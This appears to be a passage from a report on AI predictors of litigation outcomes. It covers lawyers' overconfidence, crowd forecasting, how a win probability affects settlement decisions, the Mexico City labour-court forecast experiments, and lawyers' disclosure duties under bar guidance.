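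The students in these experiments played the parties. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) tested the lawyer's role, using a legal question instead of a factual one. Over six semesters, 391 law students at two leading American schools argued a real insider-trading case in groups of three, randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as the judge. Afterwards, 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it and 40% of the judges. In most semesters the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less.

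Because the roles were assigned at random, the two groups of advocates should have agreed on average. The 30-point difference must be bias, though the experiment can't show which side was further from the truth. Spamann reminded some students to answer now as neutral observers. The difference was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, but the sample was too small to tell whether the reminder had an effect.

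### Crowds

Averaging many people's forecasts removes some of their individual errors, and the gain can be calculated exactly. If n people give probabilities p₁ to pₙ for a case with outcome y, and m is the average of their forecasts, then

(m − y)² = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − m)²

The squared error of a crowd's average forecast equals the average of its members' squared errors minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three lawyers put a claimant's chances of winning at 40%, 60% and 80%, and she wins. Their squared errors are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.187. Their average forecast is 60%, which has a squared error of 0.16. The difference, 0.027, is the variance of the three forecasts. The formula holds whatever the outcome, so the average forecast's squared error is never higher than the members' average. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, and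 three lawyers on the same side of a case will probably share one.

The best-known legal crowd is FantasySCOTUS, an online league whose members predict how each justice of the US Supreme Court will vote. In the term that began in October 2024, it got about 80% of the votes right, 15 points more than always guessing reversal would have. It got 76% of the cases right, only about two more cases than the same rule. The crowd gets credit for every easy vote in a lopsided case, but one wrong vote can make it miss the outcome of a 5–4 case. Stiglitz's model got about three more cases right than the crowd, a lead that could easily be luck.

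These figures measure accuracy, and a crowd's picks don't automatically supply a calibrated probability. If 1,000 members each think reversal is 60% likely, all 1,000 will pick reversal, and reading the share of picks as a probability would turn 60% confidence into 100%. Members would have to submit probabilities, or somebody would have to recalibrate the shares using results from past terms.

Forecasts made just before a ruling also come too late for parties deciding whether to appeal. The league exists because thousands of people enjoy following the Supreme Court, and there is no such league for eviction hearings.

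### Three claims about lawyers and predictors

The claim that lawyers are overconfident has good support, but the field data are old. Lawyers who sounded sure of reaching their goals often missed them, and randomly assigning people to a side was enough to shift their forecasts. Lawyers who doubted their chances, however, were too pessimistic. A client whose lawyer says "80%" should expect something closer to 60% or 65%, but one whose lawyer says "25%" shouldn't lower that estimate.

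The existing evidence doesn't establish that AI predictors are better calibrated than lawyers. In the most direct comparison, a class-action study by Semo and colleagues, a text classifier was better calibrated than human readers, but those readers included students and weren't representing clients. Two other comparisons with legal experts, on the 2002 Supreme Court term and on employment tribunal claims, measured only accuracy in picking outcomes. None of the three studies compared practising lawyers with a current language model on undecided cases.

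Comparing error figures across studies doesn't favor the predictors much either. The trial lawyers' ECE of about 13 points was somewhat lower than that of either language model in Saka's Strasbourg test. The cases, outcomes and mix of wins differed too much for a ranking, but a chatbot's unadjusted forecasts have no obvious advantage over a lawyer's. Recalibration removed most of the error of Semo's classifiers and may well give a predictor an advantage, but a law firm could also recalibrate its lawyers' forecasts. If its records showed that lawyers had succeeded in only 63% of the cases they gave an 80% chance, it could correct the next 80% forecast. The correction would have modest value, because the trial lawyers' success rates ranged only from about 48% to 63% while their forecasts ranged from 27% to 81%.

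The third claim is that a lawyer with a predictor does better than either alone. None of the studies described here tested it, but by the formula for crowds, combining the two helps most when their errors go in opposite directions. If claimants in some group win 60% of the time, and the lawyer estimates 80% and the predictor gives 40%, their average is exactly right. If the predictor gives 70%, the average is 75%, and the client would do better to use the predictor alone. A lawyer who knows that a witness is missing can also supply information that the predictor lacks.

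Lawyers may not combine the figures so evenly, however. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite research suggesting that people discount an outside assessment when it conflicts with what they want to believe. A lawyer who accepts the predictor's figure when it is high and explains it away when it is low would end up more overconfident than before. A firm could test for this by having its lawyers record a probability for each new case before and after seeing the predictor's figure. Once the cases ended, it could compare the Brier scores of the lawyers' first figures, their second figures, the predictor's figures, and a plain average of the lawyers' first figures and the predictor's.

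## How a win probability changes the decision to settle

A win probability changes what a client receives only if it changes her response to a settlement offer. The same error in that probability can cost her thousands of dollars or nothing, depending on what the other side has offered.

### The price of a wrong number

Suppose a claimant seeks $100,000, each side would spend $20,000 to reach judgment, and the defendant offers $50,000 to settle. If each side pays its own costs (the American rule), continuing to judgment is worth p × $100,000 − $20,000 to the claimant, where p is her chance of winning, so she should take the offer if p is below 70%. If the loser pays both sides' costs (the English rule), continuing is worth p × $100,000 − (1 − p) × $40,000, so she should take the offer only if p is below about 64%.

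In the earlier example, a predictor gave a claimant an 80% chance of winning when her true chance was 65%, so she held out for $60,000 when going on was worth $45,000. Under the American rule, she therefore turns down the $50,000 offer and ends up $5,000 worse off on average. The error matters only for offers between $45,000 and $60,000. At either probability, she should refuse an offer of $30,000 and accept one of $70,000.

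If offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the award J, a forecast f therefore costs her on average

(f − p)² × J / 2

The average loss is $1,125 for a 15-point error and $4,500 for a 30-point one. The reliability part of the Brier score averages the same squared gap, so among clients with equal sums at stake it is roughly proportional to the money they lose through miscalibration. Real offers aren't spread as evenly as the formula assumes, but it shows why one large error costs more than several small ones. Errors also cost more under the English rule, where each point of probability changes the value of continuing the case by $1,400 instead of $1,000, so a 15-point error costs about $2,200 on average.

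An inflated forecast can also make a deal impossible. A defendant who puts the claimant's chance of winning at 35% will pay up to $55,000. If the claimant knows that her true chance is 65%, she will accept $45,000 or more, so they can settle. If she relies on a forecast of 80%, her minimum rises to $60,000 and they cannot. Going to court then leaves her $5,000 worse off on average than settling at $50,000. The defendant is $35,000 worse off, because going to court costs him $85,000 on average. Under the English rule, they would fail to settle even if she had the right figure, since she would want at least $51,000 and he would pay at most $49,000.

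A slightly inflated forecast can get the plaintiff a larger settlement, though. If the two sides split the range evenly, they settle at $50,000 when she thinks her chance of winning is 65% and at $55,000 when she thinks it is 75%. At 76% there is no range left, and she goes to a trial worth $45,000 to her. She can't tell how close she is to that point because she doesn't know the defendant's estimate.

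Clients are less likely to notice the harm from a figure that is too low. If the predictor had given her a 40% chance, she would have accepted anything above $20,000, and an even split would have given her $37,500, which is $7,500 less than going to court was worth. A client who refuses an offer because of an inflated forecast eventually gets a judgment to compare with the offer, but one who settles for too little never learns what a court would have awarded. Complaints about predictors will therefore come mostly from people whose figures were too high.

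### Clients with one case and little money

These sums treat a 65% chance of $100,000 as if it were $65,000 in the bank, which suits an insurer better than a person. Suppose the claimant has $30,000 in savings. A trial would leave her with $110,000 if she wins and $10,000 if she loses. A common model of risk aversion measures the value of wealth by its logarithm, so that doubling her money is worth the same to her whatever she starts with. In thousands of dollars, the sure payment that is worth as much to her as the trial is

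110^0.65 × 10^0.35 − 30 ≈ 17.5

She should therefore accept any offer above about $17,500 rather than hold out for $45,000. If she relies on the predictor's 80% estimate, her minimum rises to about $38,100. She would still accept the $50,000 offer, which is the right choice unless her chance of winning is above about 87%. But the 15-point error raises her minimum by more than $20,000, compared with $15,000 for someone indifferent to risk, and would make her refuse a $30,000 offer she should accept.

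A tool that compares an offer with the average award and recommends "reject" may give bad advice even if its win probability is perfectly calibrated, because it doesn't account for how badly a loss would hurt the client or how long she can wait. The client has to supply that information.

### The Mexico City experiments

The best evidence on how people respond to a forecast comes from experiments in Mexico City's labour court, where dismissed workers sue for severance pay. In *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018) worked with the court to give personal forecasts to randomly chosen litigants. A peer-reviewed version (Sadka and colleagues, 2024) has the same main conclusions. The predictor was simple by today's standards, but the findings on how people react to a forecast are less likely to be out of date.

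The law entitles most dismissed workers to at least 90 days' wages, but only 27% of workers surveyed knew about the 90 days. The workers collected about half the legal minimum on average, and more than half of those who won a judgment collected nothing because employers hid assets or went bankrupt. In the first experiment, workers put their chance of winning at 79% and employers' lawyers put their own side's chance at 68%, for a total of 147%.

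The team built its predictor from 2,158 closed cases at first and 5,005 later, using only facts from the initial filing, such as wage, length of service, type of lawyer and the items claimed. An assistant spent about five minutes explaining the prediction sheet to the parties. On a sample sheet for a man who had earned 350 pesos a day for six years, the legal minimum was 44,110 pesos. He had a predicted 65% chance of settling, for 26,052 pesos on average, and a 3.4% chance of winning a judgment and collecting 50,925 pesos. He would get nothing in nearly all other cases, so the expected total was 18,699 pesos, about 42% of the legal minimum.

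| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | March to May 2016 | October 2016 to February 2017 | May 2017 to August 2018 |
| Participants | 636 cases at any stage | 1,096 cases at their first hearing | 1,929 workers who had not yet hired a lawyer |
| Settled without a forecast | 6.2% on the day | 16.5% on the day | 38.7% within two months |
| Increase with a forecast | 5.2 points | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |

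Sadka and colleagues describe the first increase as 75%, although the figures in the table imply slightly more than 80%. The increase in phase 2 could be due to chance. The numbers on the sheet seem to have mattered, because a leaflet that only advertised the court's free mediators had no effect on settlement. The parties did not simply copy the forecast, since only 29% of settlements in the forecast group were within 25% of the predicted sum, compared with 24% in the control group.

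In phase 2, the two sides received different sheets. Both sheets showed the expected settlement, but the worker's also showed how often workers who continued their cases collected nothing, and the employer's also showed how much winning workers collected on average. Each side therefore saw mainly its own reason to settle. Court mediators had suggested this design, which makes phase 2 a test of a forecast plus a nudge. Phase 1 is the cleaner test of the forecast because both sides saw the same sheet.

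### Only when the worker was in the room

Workers attended only 18% of the hearings in the first two phases, and their lawyers usually went without them. When the worker attended, the forecast raised the same-day settlement rate from 23% to 38%. When only the lawyers were there, it made almost no difference.

If lawyers had passed the sheet on afterwards, the gap should have closed, but about 42 months on, the forecast still had no effect in cases where the worker had been absent. Sadka and colleagues conclude that lawyers kept the information to themselves. Workers who attend may differ from those who don't, so the team also used the hearing time, which the court assigns at random and which affects attendance, and got a similar result.

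The lawyers had reasons to keep quiet. Private lawyers typically charged 2,000 pesos (about $100) to file a case and then took 30% of whatever the worker collected. The median lawyer had more than 30 open cases, so he could lose one with little harm and wait years for a judgment. Closed cases that ended in a judgment took 2.4 years on average. The median worker discounted future money at 50% a year, so 100 pesos from a judgment that far away was worth about 38 pesos today.

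Incentives can also push a lawyer toward settling. In the $100,000 example, a lawyer who pays the $20,000 of costs herself and takes a third of the winnings would get $16,667 from the $50,000 offer and at most $13,333 from a trial, so she gains from settling however strong the claim is. Her client, who bears no costs, does better on average by refusing if the chance of winning is above 50%. In either situation, a forecast that reaches only the lawyer may not change what the client does.

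### Whether the workers gained

By 2020, nearly 90% of the cases from the first two phases had ended:

| Outcome | No forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 41.3% | 47.8% |
| Worker won a ruling | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Worker lost a ruling | 26.9% | 19.6% |
| Dropped or expired | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Still open | 11.9% | 13.1% |

Sadka and colleagues take this to mean that the forecasts turned defeats into settlements. But the two columns are not quite comparable, because about 71% of the forecast group came from phase 2, compared with 51% of the control group, and phase 2 cases were newer and more likely to settle on the day. The team's regression, which allows for differences between sections of the court, gives a long-run effect of about zero across all cases, because most workers were absent. For workers who attended, it gives an increase of about 9 points on a base of 50%, and chance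 alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The evidence for a lasting effect is stronger among workers with private lawyers, for whom the estimated effect is about 15 points.

The effect on awards is also ambiguous. The team compared what workers were awarded, after lawyers' fees and discounted for delay. The average award hardly changed, even for workers who attended, but a measure that gives more weight to small sums showed a clear gain for those who did. This is probably because more workers received something modest and fewer received either nothing or a very large award. That is probably a good trade for someone who is out of work and discounts the future steeply. It also fits the risk-averse claimant above, who should accept much less than the average value of a trial.

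Phase 3 gives the clearest sign that people were better off. Two months after getting a forecast, workers were 7 percentage points less likely to have stopped paying for a basic service such as electricity or rent, and nearly 7 points less likely to have lacked money for food. About three quarters of participants answered those questions. Their reported happiness did not change measurably.

### How accurate the Mexican forecasts were

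The forecasts themselves may have been far too optimistic. Sadka and colleagues chose their models by the correlation between predicted and actual results. Correlation would be the same if every forecast were doubled, so it does not measure calibration.

The published figures allow a rough check of the predictor's accuracy. It gave workers an average chance of winning of 41% in phase 1 and 33% in phase 2. The control group drew almost equally on both phases, so its average was about 37%. By 2020, workers had won only about 19% of the control-group cases that ended in a ruling, roughly 40 out of 214. The true gap looks even wider, because the 19% counts every ruling for the worker, while the files used to build the predictor counted only wins on which the worker had collected money.

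Some of the gap may be a selection effect, if employers settled the cases they expected to lose. The training data had a similar problem, because 29% of the cases filed in 2011 and 2012 were still open when the team built the first model, and the assistants told the parties this. Settlements nearly always came within two years of filing, so the open cases probably affected the predicted settlement sums less than the predicted chances of winning.

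A forecast of 37% was still much closer to 19% than the workers' own estimate of 80%. A badly calibrated predictor can therefore improve a decision if it replaces a worse estimate, but it doesn't help a client whose lawyer already has a better one.

In phase 3, workers started out 89% sure of winning. The sheet with the forecast lowered this by only six percentage points on average, and seven in ten workers didn't lower their estimate at all. Settlements still rose, so the win probability may not have persuaded them. The typical settlement may have mattered more to workers who had no idea what their claim was worth, because it would let them recognise a normal offer.

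### Buying a forecast and showing it

In Mexico, the researchers handed out the forecasts. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, asks when a party would buy a forecast and whether she would show it to the other side. Casey and Niblett (2020), in *Will Robot Judges Change Litigation and Settlement Outcomes?*, modelled AI in litigation earlier but did not include the choice of whether to reveal a forecast.

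Gans assumes that the predictor is always right, that its forecasts can't be faked, and that each side knows whether the other has bought one. A claimant who learns from a forecast that she will win shows it to the defendant. If she learns that she will lose, she says nothing, but the defendant knows that she bought a forecast and infers from her silence that she will lose.

Suppose both sides agree that the claimant has a 60% chance of winning $100,000, and a trial would cost her $20,000 and the defendant $40,000. She would accept any settlement above $40,000 and he would pay up to $100,000, so they split the difference and settle at $70,000. If he buys a forecast that is always right, they settle at $110,000 when it favours her, and she drops the case when it doesn't. That averages $66,000, so he would pay up to $4,000 for the forecast. But both do better if they settle before he buys it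 and share the savings. If the forecast costs $3,000, they settle at $67,500. The claimant gets $2,500 less than she would if no forecast were available, even though nobody buys it.

Parties want forecasts because they disagree about who will win. If a claimant puts their own chance of winning at 80%, the defendant puts it at 35%, and a trial would cost each of them $20,000, they will go to trial. Each would pay up to $20,000 for a perfect forecast, because each expects it to prove them right and end the case without a trial. In Gans's model, one party buys the forecast and the two then settle, provided their costs differ enough. If the costs are equal, as here, each would prefer the other to pay, and Gans leaves that problem unsolved.

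Gans also concludes that, when the parties would otherwise go to trial, buyers will pay less for a forecast under the English cost rule than under the American one. His formulas don't always support this. In the example just given, they make the forecast worth $24,000 to the claimant under the English rule and $20,000 under the American rule.

The argument about silence is the most likely to fail in practice. A chatbot forecast costs little and is private, so the other side can't infer anything from not being shown one. A claimant can also ask many times and show only the best answer. If a chatbot's answers about a 65% claim scatter around the true figure with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of ten answers will average about 80%. That forecast is genuine but badly misleading, so an opponent should ask how many forecasts the claimant obtained and how she worded the question.

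### Newer experiments

In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, a talk at the University of Hong Kong, Niblett (2025) described an empirical study of how settlements change when the parties know what an algorithm predicts. The abstract lists likely benefits, such as lower costs and more settlements, but gives no results. It also mentions that judges might use the same kind of algorithm. A forecast could then become accurate because the judge had read it, so calibration against rulings would no longer show that the forecast was a sound interpretation of the law. Niblett co-founded Blue J, a company that sells AI tools to tax and legal professionals.

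Hakimov and colleagues (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, registered an experiment that ran in June 2026 with 3,200 planned participants. Pairs bargained over 100 points, and each person had a private fallback, which represented the expected value of a trial. In one version, each side requested a number of points. If the requests added up to more than 100, an algorithm estimated both fallbacks from the requests and could propose a compromise. For example, with requests of 60 and 55 and estimated fallbacks of 40 and 35, it would divide the 25 points left after the fallbacks equally and propose 52.5 and 47.5.

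By July, the researchers had noted that people's requests did not differ significantly with and without the algorithm, but they had posted no results on agreements or earnings. The experiment may show whether a machine's proposal can lead to an agreement after negotiation fails, but it does not include a forecast of a court's decision. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have given litigants a win probability from a current language model and recorded what they settled for.

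### What lawyers and insurers report

In the absence of experiments, the evidence consists of complaints from lawyers. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* quotes lawyers who say that clients who consult AI come to negotiations with unrealistic expectations and wrong or irrelevant case law, and second-guess their lawyers more often. This is plausible, given how overconfident chatbots have been in tests. But lawyers are an interested party when a client questions their advice, and they are least likely to remember a client whose chatbot persuaded her to accept a sensible offer.

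Litigants also had unrealistic expectations before chatbots existed. The Mexican workers in phase 3 had no lawyer or language model, and they were 89% sure of winning. To show that chatbots make expectations less realistic, researchers would have to record clients' estimates before and after they consult one.

*The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements* (Rabb, 2026), an article in a trade magazine for insurers, reports that a growing number of claimants' law firms test their arguments on online mock juries of up to 1,200 people, search data for sympathetic jurors and courts, and use AI to analyse both sides' arguments. Nick Kosiavelon, who defends insurers, describes opponents from Morgan & Morgan who had detailed information on every potential juror within an hour of seeing the list. The magazine could not reach the firm for comment. The account comes from people who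 pay these claims or defend against them, and it doesn't separate the effect of software from other causes of rising awards.

If the account is right, these firms are changing the outcome as well as forecasting it. A better choice of court or jury can raise the size of the award. If the expected award rises from $100,000 to $150,000, the claimant with a 65% chance should accept no less than $77,500, up from $45,000. With the award still at $100,000, her win probability would have to rise by more than 30 points to increase her minimum that much.

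### Who has the better data

Both complaints suggest that claimants now have access to forecasting tools. Whether this makes the two sides more equal depends on what data the tools contain. In *Game Over*, Eidenmüller (2024) expects AI to give both parties more information and to make quick agreement in the middle of the bargaining range normal, but he also expects sophisticated negotiators to shift that range in their own favour.

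Engstrom and Engstrom (2023) argue in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* that the advantage will go to companies that face the same kind of claim repeatedly. These companies know what they paid in thousands of confidential settlements, and a person suing once can't look those figures up. The main example is Colossus, a program that many large American car insurers have used to value injury claims. An adjuster enters the injuries, the treatment, the claimant's lawyer and other details, and the program returns a recommended settlement range. Some insurers require a supervisor's approval for adjusters to go outside it.

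A review by the consulting firm McKinsey found that the insurer Allstate paid about 20% less on claims processed with the Colossus program. Some of that reduction may have been waste, since the program probably also reduced payments on fraudulent claims. Critics allege that some insurers left large awards out of the program's data or lowered its results by 10% to 20%. Claimants couldn't check the results because they had no settlement data of their own.

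An accurate forecast can also help an insurer pay less. Engstrom and Engstrom put the median jury award in a car accident case at $17,000 in 2005. A claimant with a 70% chance of winning that sum and $8,000 in costs would net an average of only $3,900 by going to court. An insurer that would once have offered her $12,000 can offer $9,600, and she would still do better to accept. A perfectly calibrated predictor would give her the same reason to accept.

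Large companies can also use predictors to choose which cases to fight. Engstrom and Engstrom describe tools, developed for Walmart with a law firm and a technology company, that predict the outcome and cost of recurring disputes such as slip-and-fall claims. A company with such tools can settle strong claims early and take weak ones to judgment, which Engstrom and Engstrom call the "litigation of losers". As more public judgments come from weak claims, the awards that later courts use for comparison fall.

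Settling strong claims also biases the predictors available to everyone else. In the earlier example of 1,000 similar disputes, claimants had a 60% chance on average, but a predictor trained on judgments said 39% because the strong claims had settled. A company with its own settlement files can work out something close to 60%. If the two sides split the range evenly, a claimant who trusts the public figure settles for $49,500 instead of $60,000. The two sides are also more likely to settle, since the claimant would now accept as little as $19,000 instead of $40,000. A rise in settlements after predictors come into use is therefore weak evidence that predictors have made bargaining fairer.

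It is uncertain how far this has already happened. Claimants won 70% of the federal cases that reached judgment in 1985 and have won 40% or fewer in recent decades, but Engstrom and Engstrom list other possible causes, including a different mix of cases and less favourable law. They also concede that a well-informed defendant sometimes gains by sharing what it knows, because that avoids a trial. Alexander thinks people on low and middle incomes might benefit, since a lawyer who is less uncertain about a case can afford to charge less for it. That depends on the forecast being right for those clients, and biased public data make an accurate forecast less likely.

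Better public data would help more than a better algorithm. The Mexican predictor could show workers a typical settlement because employers there register nearly all settlements with the court, to stop the worker from pursuing the case. The legal scholar Stephen Yeazell has proposed an American database listing the damages claimed, the place of filing and the sum paid. Engstrom and Engstrom, who cite his proposal, doubt that it will happen, partly because about half of injury claimants with lawyers settle before filing a lawsuit.

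A forecast from a public body may also serve that body's interests. According to HKU Bulletin's *The Appeal of Machine Justice*, courthouses in mainland China have machines that tell people their chances before they sue, and Benjamin Chen argues that AI in the courts serves the Communist Party's needs as well as those of citizens. The Mexico City court wanted to reduce its backlog, and its mediators proposed the sheets that mainly showed each side the risk of continuing the case. A litigant who gets a free forecast from a court should ask to see the other side's sheet.

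## What lawyers owe clients, opponents and courts when they use a forecast

In the Mexico City experiments, lawyers who attended without their clients apparently did not tell them the forecast. Any client whose lawyer uses a predictor likewise learns the win probability, and how far to trust it, only if the lawyer tells her.

Rules of professional conduct govern what the lawyer must tell the client. Each US state adopts its own rules, and most follow the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). The ABA and the state bars also publish opinions on how the rules apply to new situations. These opinions are usually advisory, but a lawyer who ignored them would have trouble defending herself at a disciplinary hearing.

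### Duties that predate AI

The client usually decides whether to settle, and Model Rule 1.2 requires the lawyer to abide by that decision. But government lawyers may have the authority to settle that a private client would ordinarily hold, according to a note in the conduct rules reproduced by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024), and many liability policies let the insurer settle for the policyholder.

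Under Model Rule 1.4, a lawyer must promptly tell a client about a settlement offer, unless the client has already said what she would accept or refuse, and must explain matters well enough for her to make informed decisions. If a predictor values a claim at $45,000 and the lawyer rejects a $30,000 offer without telling the client, the lawyer has broken the rule even if the valuation is right, because a client with little money may sensibly accept much less.

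Lawyers must also be competent. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets this to mean that a lawyer should understand a system's capabilities, data sources and limitations before using it for a client, and reassess it after updates. An update can make a predictor's calibration table wrong, because the table describes only one version.

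The same guidance requires lawyers to review and verify what AI produces. A lawyer can quickly look up a citation, but she can't look up whether a 70% forecast is right. She can check whether the tool had the correct facts, whether its past probabilities matched the results, and whether the case has some feature the tool didn't account for. If no one has tested the tool on similar cases, she can't verify the figure and should use it only to prompt her own thinking.

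Finally, a lawyer must exercise independent judgment and give candid advice, though she may still agree with the tool. A lawyer who reads the file, writes down 50%, then sees the tool's 55% and decides it is probably closer has exercised judgment, but one who starts from 55% and then finds reasons for it may not have. The client can't tell the difference, but the lawyer can easily show it by writing down her estimate before looking at the tool's figure.

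### What bar authorities have written about forecasts

In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee wrote that a lawyer must consult the client when the output of generative AI will influence a significant decision in the case, such as when the lawyer uses it to evaluate likely litigation outcomes. The committee reasoned that a client would want to know whether her lawyer is exercising independent judgment or deferring to a tool.

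The opinion concerns generative AI, so its terms cover a win probability from a chatbot but not one from decision trees like those of Lera and colleagues. This distinction is odd, since a client has the same reason to want to know about either. The committee also didn't discuss calibration, so a lawyer could follow the opinion by telling the client which tool was used and what it predicted, without mentioning how often its predictions had come true.

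California's current guidance is less strict. A lawyer must consider telling the client about AI use, and disclosure "may be appropriate" where AI materially affects decision-making. A draft comment to the state's Rule 1.4 went further. Dent (2026), in *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*, quotes it as requiring lawyers to give clients enough information about AI use whenever it "materially affects the scope, cost, manner, or decision-making process" of the representation. That requirement would clearly apply when a lawyer bases a recommendation to settle on a predicted win probability.

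That draft has not become a rule. The responsible committee revised its proposals after a first round of comments and opened a second round that ended in August, according to Morris (2026), who commented in both. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers six rules, including those on competence, communication and candour to courts. The State Bar's *Public Comment* page lists amendments on AI as open for comment until January 12, 2027.

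Elsewhere, authorities mostly apply existing duties to AI. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) lists predicting litigation outcomes among the capabilities of tools lawyers now routinely encounter, and says AI creates no new ethical duties. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, include separate guidelines on "consequential uses", on client authority, and on disclosure and consent. A New York City Bar Association committee wants a national framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct requires solicitors to put clients in a position to make informed decisions, and has no special rule for forecasts.

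### How firms use forecasts

In early 2026, a survey asked AI and innovation leaders at 300 US law firms whether AI could accurately predict case results. *Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool* (Bardash) reports that 62% said yes with some limitations, 17% said the tools were not accurate enough, and 21% were unsure. Nobody seems to have given an unqualified yes, although the survey may not have offered that answer. The respondents promote AI within their firms, so they may be more favourable to it than their colleagues. The survey also measured opinion, and a firm that has never compared its forecasts with results has little basis for any of the three answers.

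Bardash also reports that lawyers mostly use the predictive functions to confirm their thinking about strategy or find weaknesses in it, and seldom to calculate the chance of winning. This is a sensible way to use a tool with unknown calibration, but it makes it easy for a lawyer to think that the tool had no influence on her advice and that she has nothing to disclose.

### The case for disclosing a track record

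Opinion 512 entitles the client to know that a tool influenced the advice. There is also an argument that she should learn how well the tool has done in the past:

1. The forecast influences a decision that belongs to the client.
2. A lawyer owes the client whatever is material to her decisions.
3. A tool's track record is material to a decision that relies on its forecast.
4. So the lawyer owes the client the tool's track record.

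A forecast can influence a lawyer's advice even when it agrees with what she already thought. It did so if she would have reconsidered her advice had the tool given 30% instead of 70%. If she would have ignored the 30%, it's unclear why she consulted the tool. This argument doesn't give people a right to see the figure when a firm uses a predictor to decide whether to take their case and turns them away, because that decision is the firm's own.

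**Materiality.** Lawyers don't have to tell clients everything they considered. In *Moy v Pettman Smith* (2005), a barrister advised her client at the courthouse door to refuse a settlement offer, and the client ended up with less. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that the barrister had not been negligent, although she had not explained all her reasoning. The American rule requires lawyers to explain what a client reasonably needs to know to make an informed decision. So the claim is sound only if "material" means something that could change a reasonable client's choice.

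A forecasting tool's track record is material to a client when it would change her decision. Suppose a tool gives a claimant a 70% chance of winning, but claimants with that forecast have won only 55% of the time. With $100,000 at stake and $20,000 in costs, the record lowers the expected value of her case from $50,000 to $35,000, so she should accept a $40,000 offer that she would otherwise refuse. The record wouldn't matter for a $70,000 offer, which she should accept in either case.

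Lawyers have always given clients estimates without a track record. A lawyer who puts a client's chances at 70% doesn't add that trial lawyers who sounded confident often missed their goals, and nobody disciplines her for leaving it out. It seems inconsistent to demand a track record when software supplies the same number.

Software can make enough forecasts to test its accuracy, but an individual lawyer usually can't. If a tool gave 400 claimants a 70% chance and 280 won, the true rate for such forecasts is very probably within five points of 70%. If a lawyer gave 20 clients a 70% chance and 14 won, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The client can also ask the lawyer which witness worries her and why, and the lawyer is accountable for her answer. A chatbot gives reasons as well, but fluent reasons don't show that its figure is right, and the State Bar of California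 warns that generative AI encourages trust by sounding confident.

The objection still has some force, because a lawyer can avoid a duty that applies only to software by adopting the tool's number as her own opinion. A better rule would require anyone who gives a client a percentage to say what supports it, whether or not it came from software. Most lawyers would then have to say that they were relying on experience they had never checked. None of the bar guidance described here requires this.

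A lawyer who relies on a forecast should tell the client that she used a tool, whether anyone has tested it on similar cases and, if so, what the results were. Clients don't always need a full statistical report, especially when a settlement offer is so high or so low that no plausible correction to the forecast would change the lawyer's advice.

### What a useful disclosure contains

An invented example shows how short a useful disclosure can be. The client is a worker suing for unpaid wages.

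| Item | What the lawyer tells the client |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 70%, from one run of the tool |
| What counts as a win | A judgment for the worker, even for less than he claimed |
| Test cases | 412 wage claims in the same state, all decided after the tool's training ended |
| Calibration | Of 60 claims given between 65% and 75%, workers won 33 (55%) |
| Date | The lawyer ran the forecast on November 3, 2026, using the version in the test |
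| Information used | The complaint, the contract and the payslips, but nothing from the employer |
| When the tool declines | It gave no forecast for 90 of the 412 claims because it was too unsure |

The calibration row is the most useful but needs careful reading. With only 60 cases, a 55% result is consistent with a true win rate of about 42% to 67%. The tool is probably too optimistic about claims like this one. With the stakes in the earlier example, a $40,000 offer looks acceptable at 55%, but at 67% the case would be worth $47,000 and the client should refuse. A lawyer who explained this would give the client a reason to negotiate for a few thousand dollars more before accepting.

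The other rows help the client judge whether the 55% applies to him. If the lawyer has seen the employer's documents and the tool had no access to them, her adjustment may deserve more weight than the tool's forecast. The row on declining matters because the calibration figures cover only the 322 claims for which the tool gave a forecast. An estimate for a claim it declined would need a different basis.

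A general notice at the start of the relationship isn't enough. The IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, offers a sample notice of AI practices that firms can adapt for engagement papers or websites. Such a notice can tell a client that the firm uses AI, but the forecast's track record is useful when the client has to decide on an offer, and neither the forecast nor the offer exists at the start.

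For many tools, an honest disclosure would read, "Nobody has published a test of this tool's probabilities on cases like yours." This applies to the strongest public chatbots as of December 2026. Clients may not act on such a warning, just as most of the Mexican workers kept to their own estimates. A lawyer would do better to put the warning in money, by telling the client what amount to compare the offer with if the forecast is 15 percentage points too high.

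### When a forecast turns out wrong

A client who loses after a forecast that she had a 70% chance of winning may want to sue her lawyer. To win a negligence claim, she generally has to show that the lawyer owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent lawyer, and so caused her a loss. Losing the case doesn't in itself show negligence, because even when forecasts are well calibrated, about 30% of clients given a 70% chance will lose.

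Courts look at how the lawyer reached the opinion. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a $100,000 award against a divorce lawyer who had not researched whether his client had a claim to part of her husband's retirement benefits. The court accepted that a lawyer may be wrong about an unsettled point of law, but only after reasonable research. By analogy, a lawyer who used a tested predictor, entered the facts correctly and considered what it had missed should be safe even if the forecast was wrong. A lawyer who repeated a chatbot's figure without asking whether anyone had tested it would be much more likely to be held liable.

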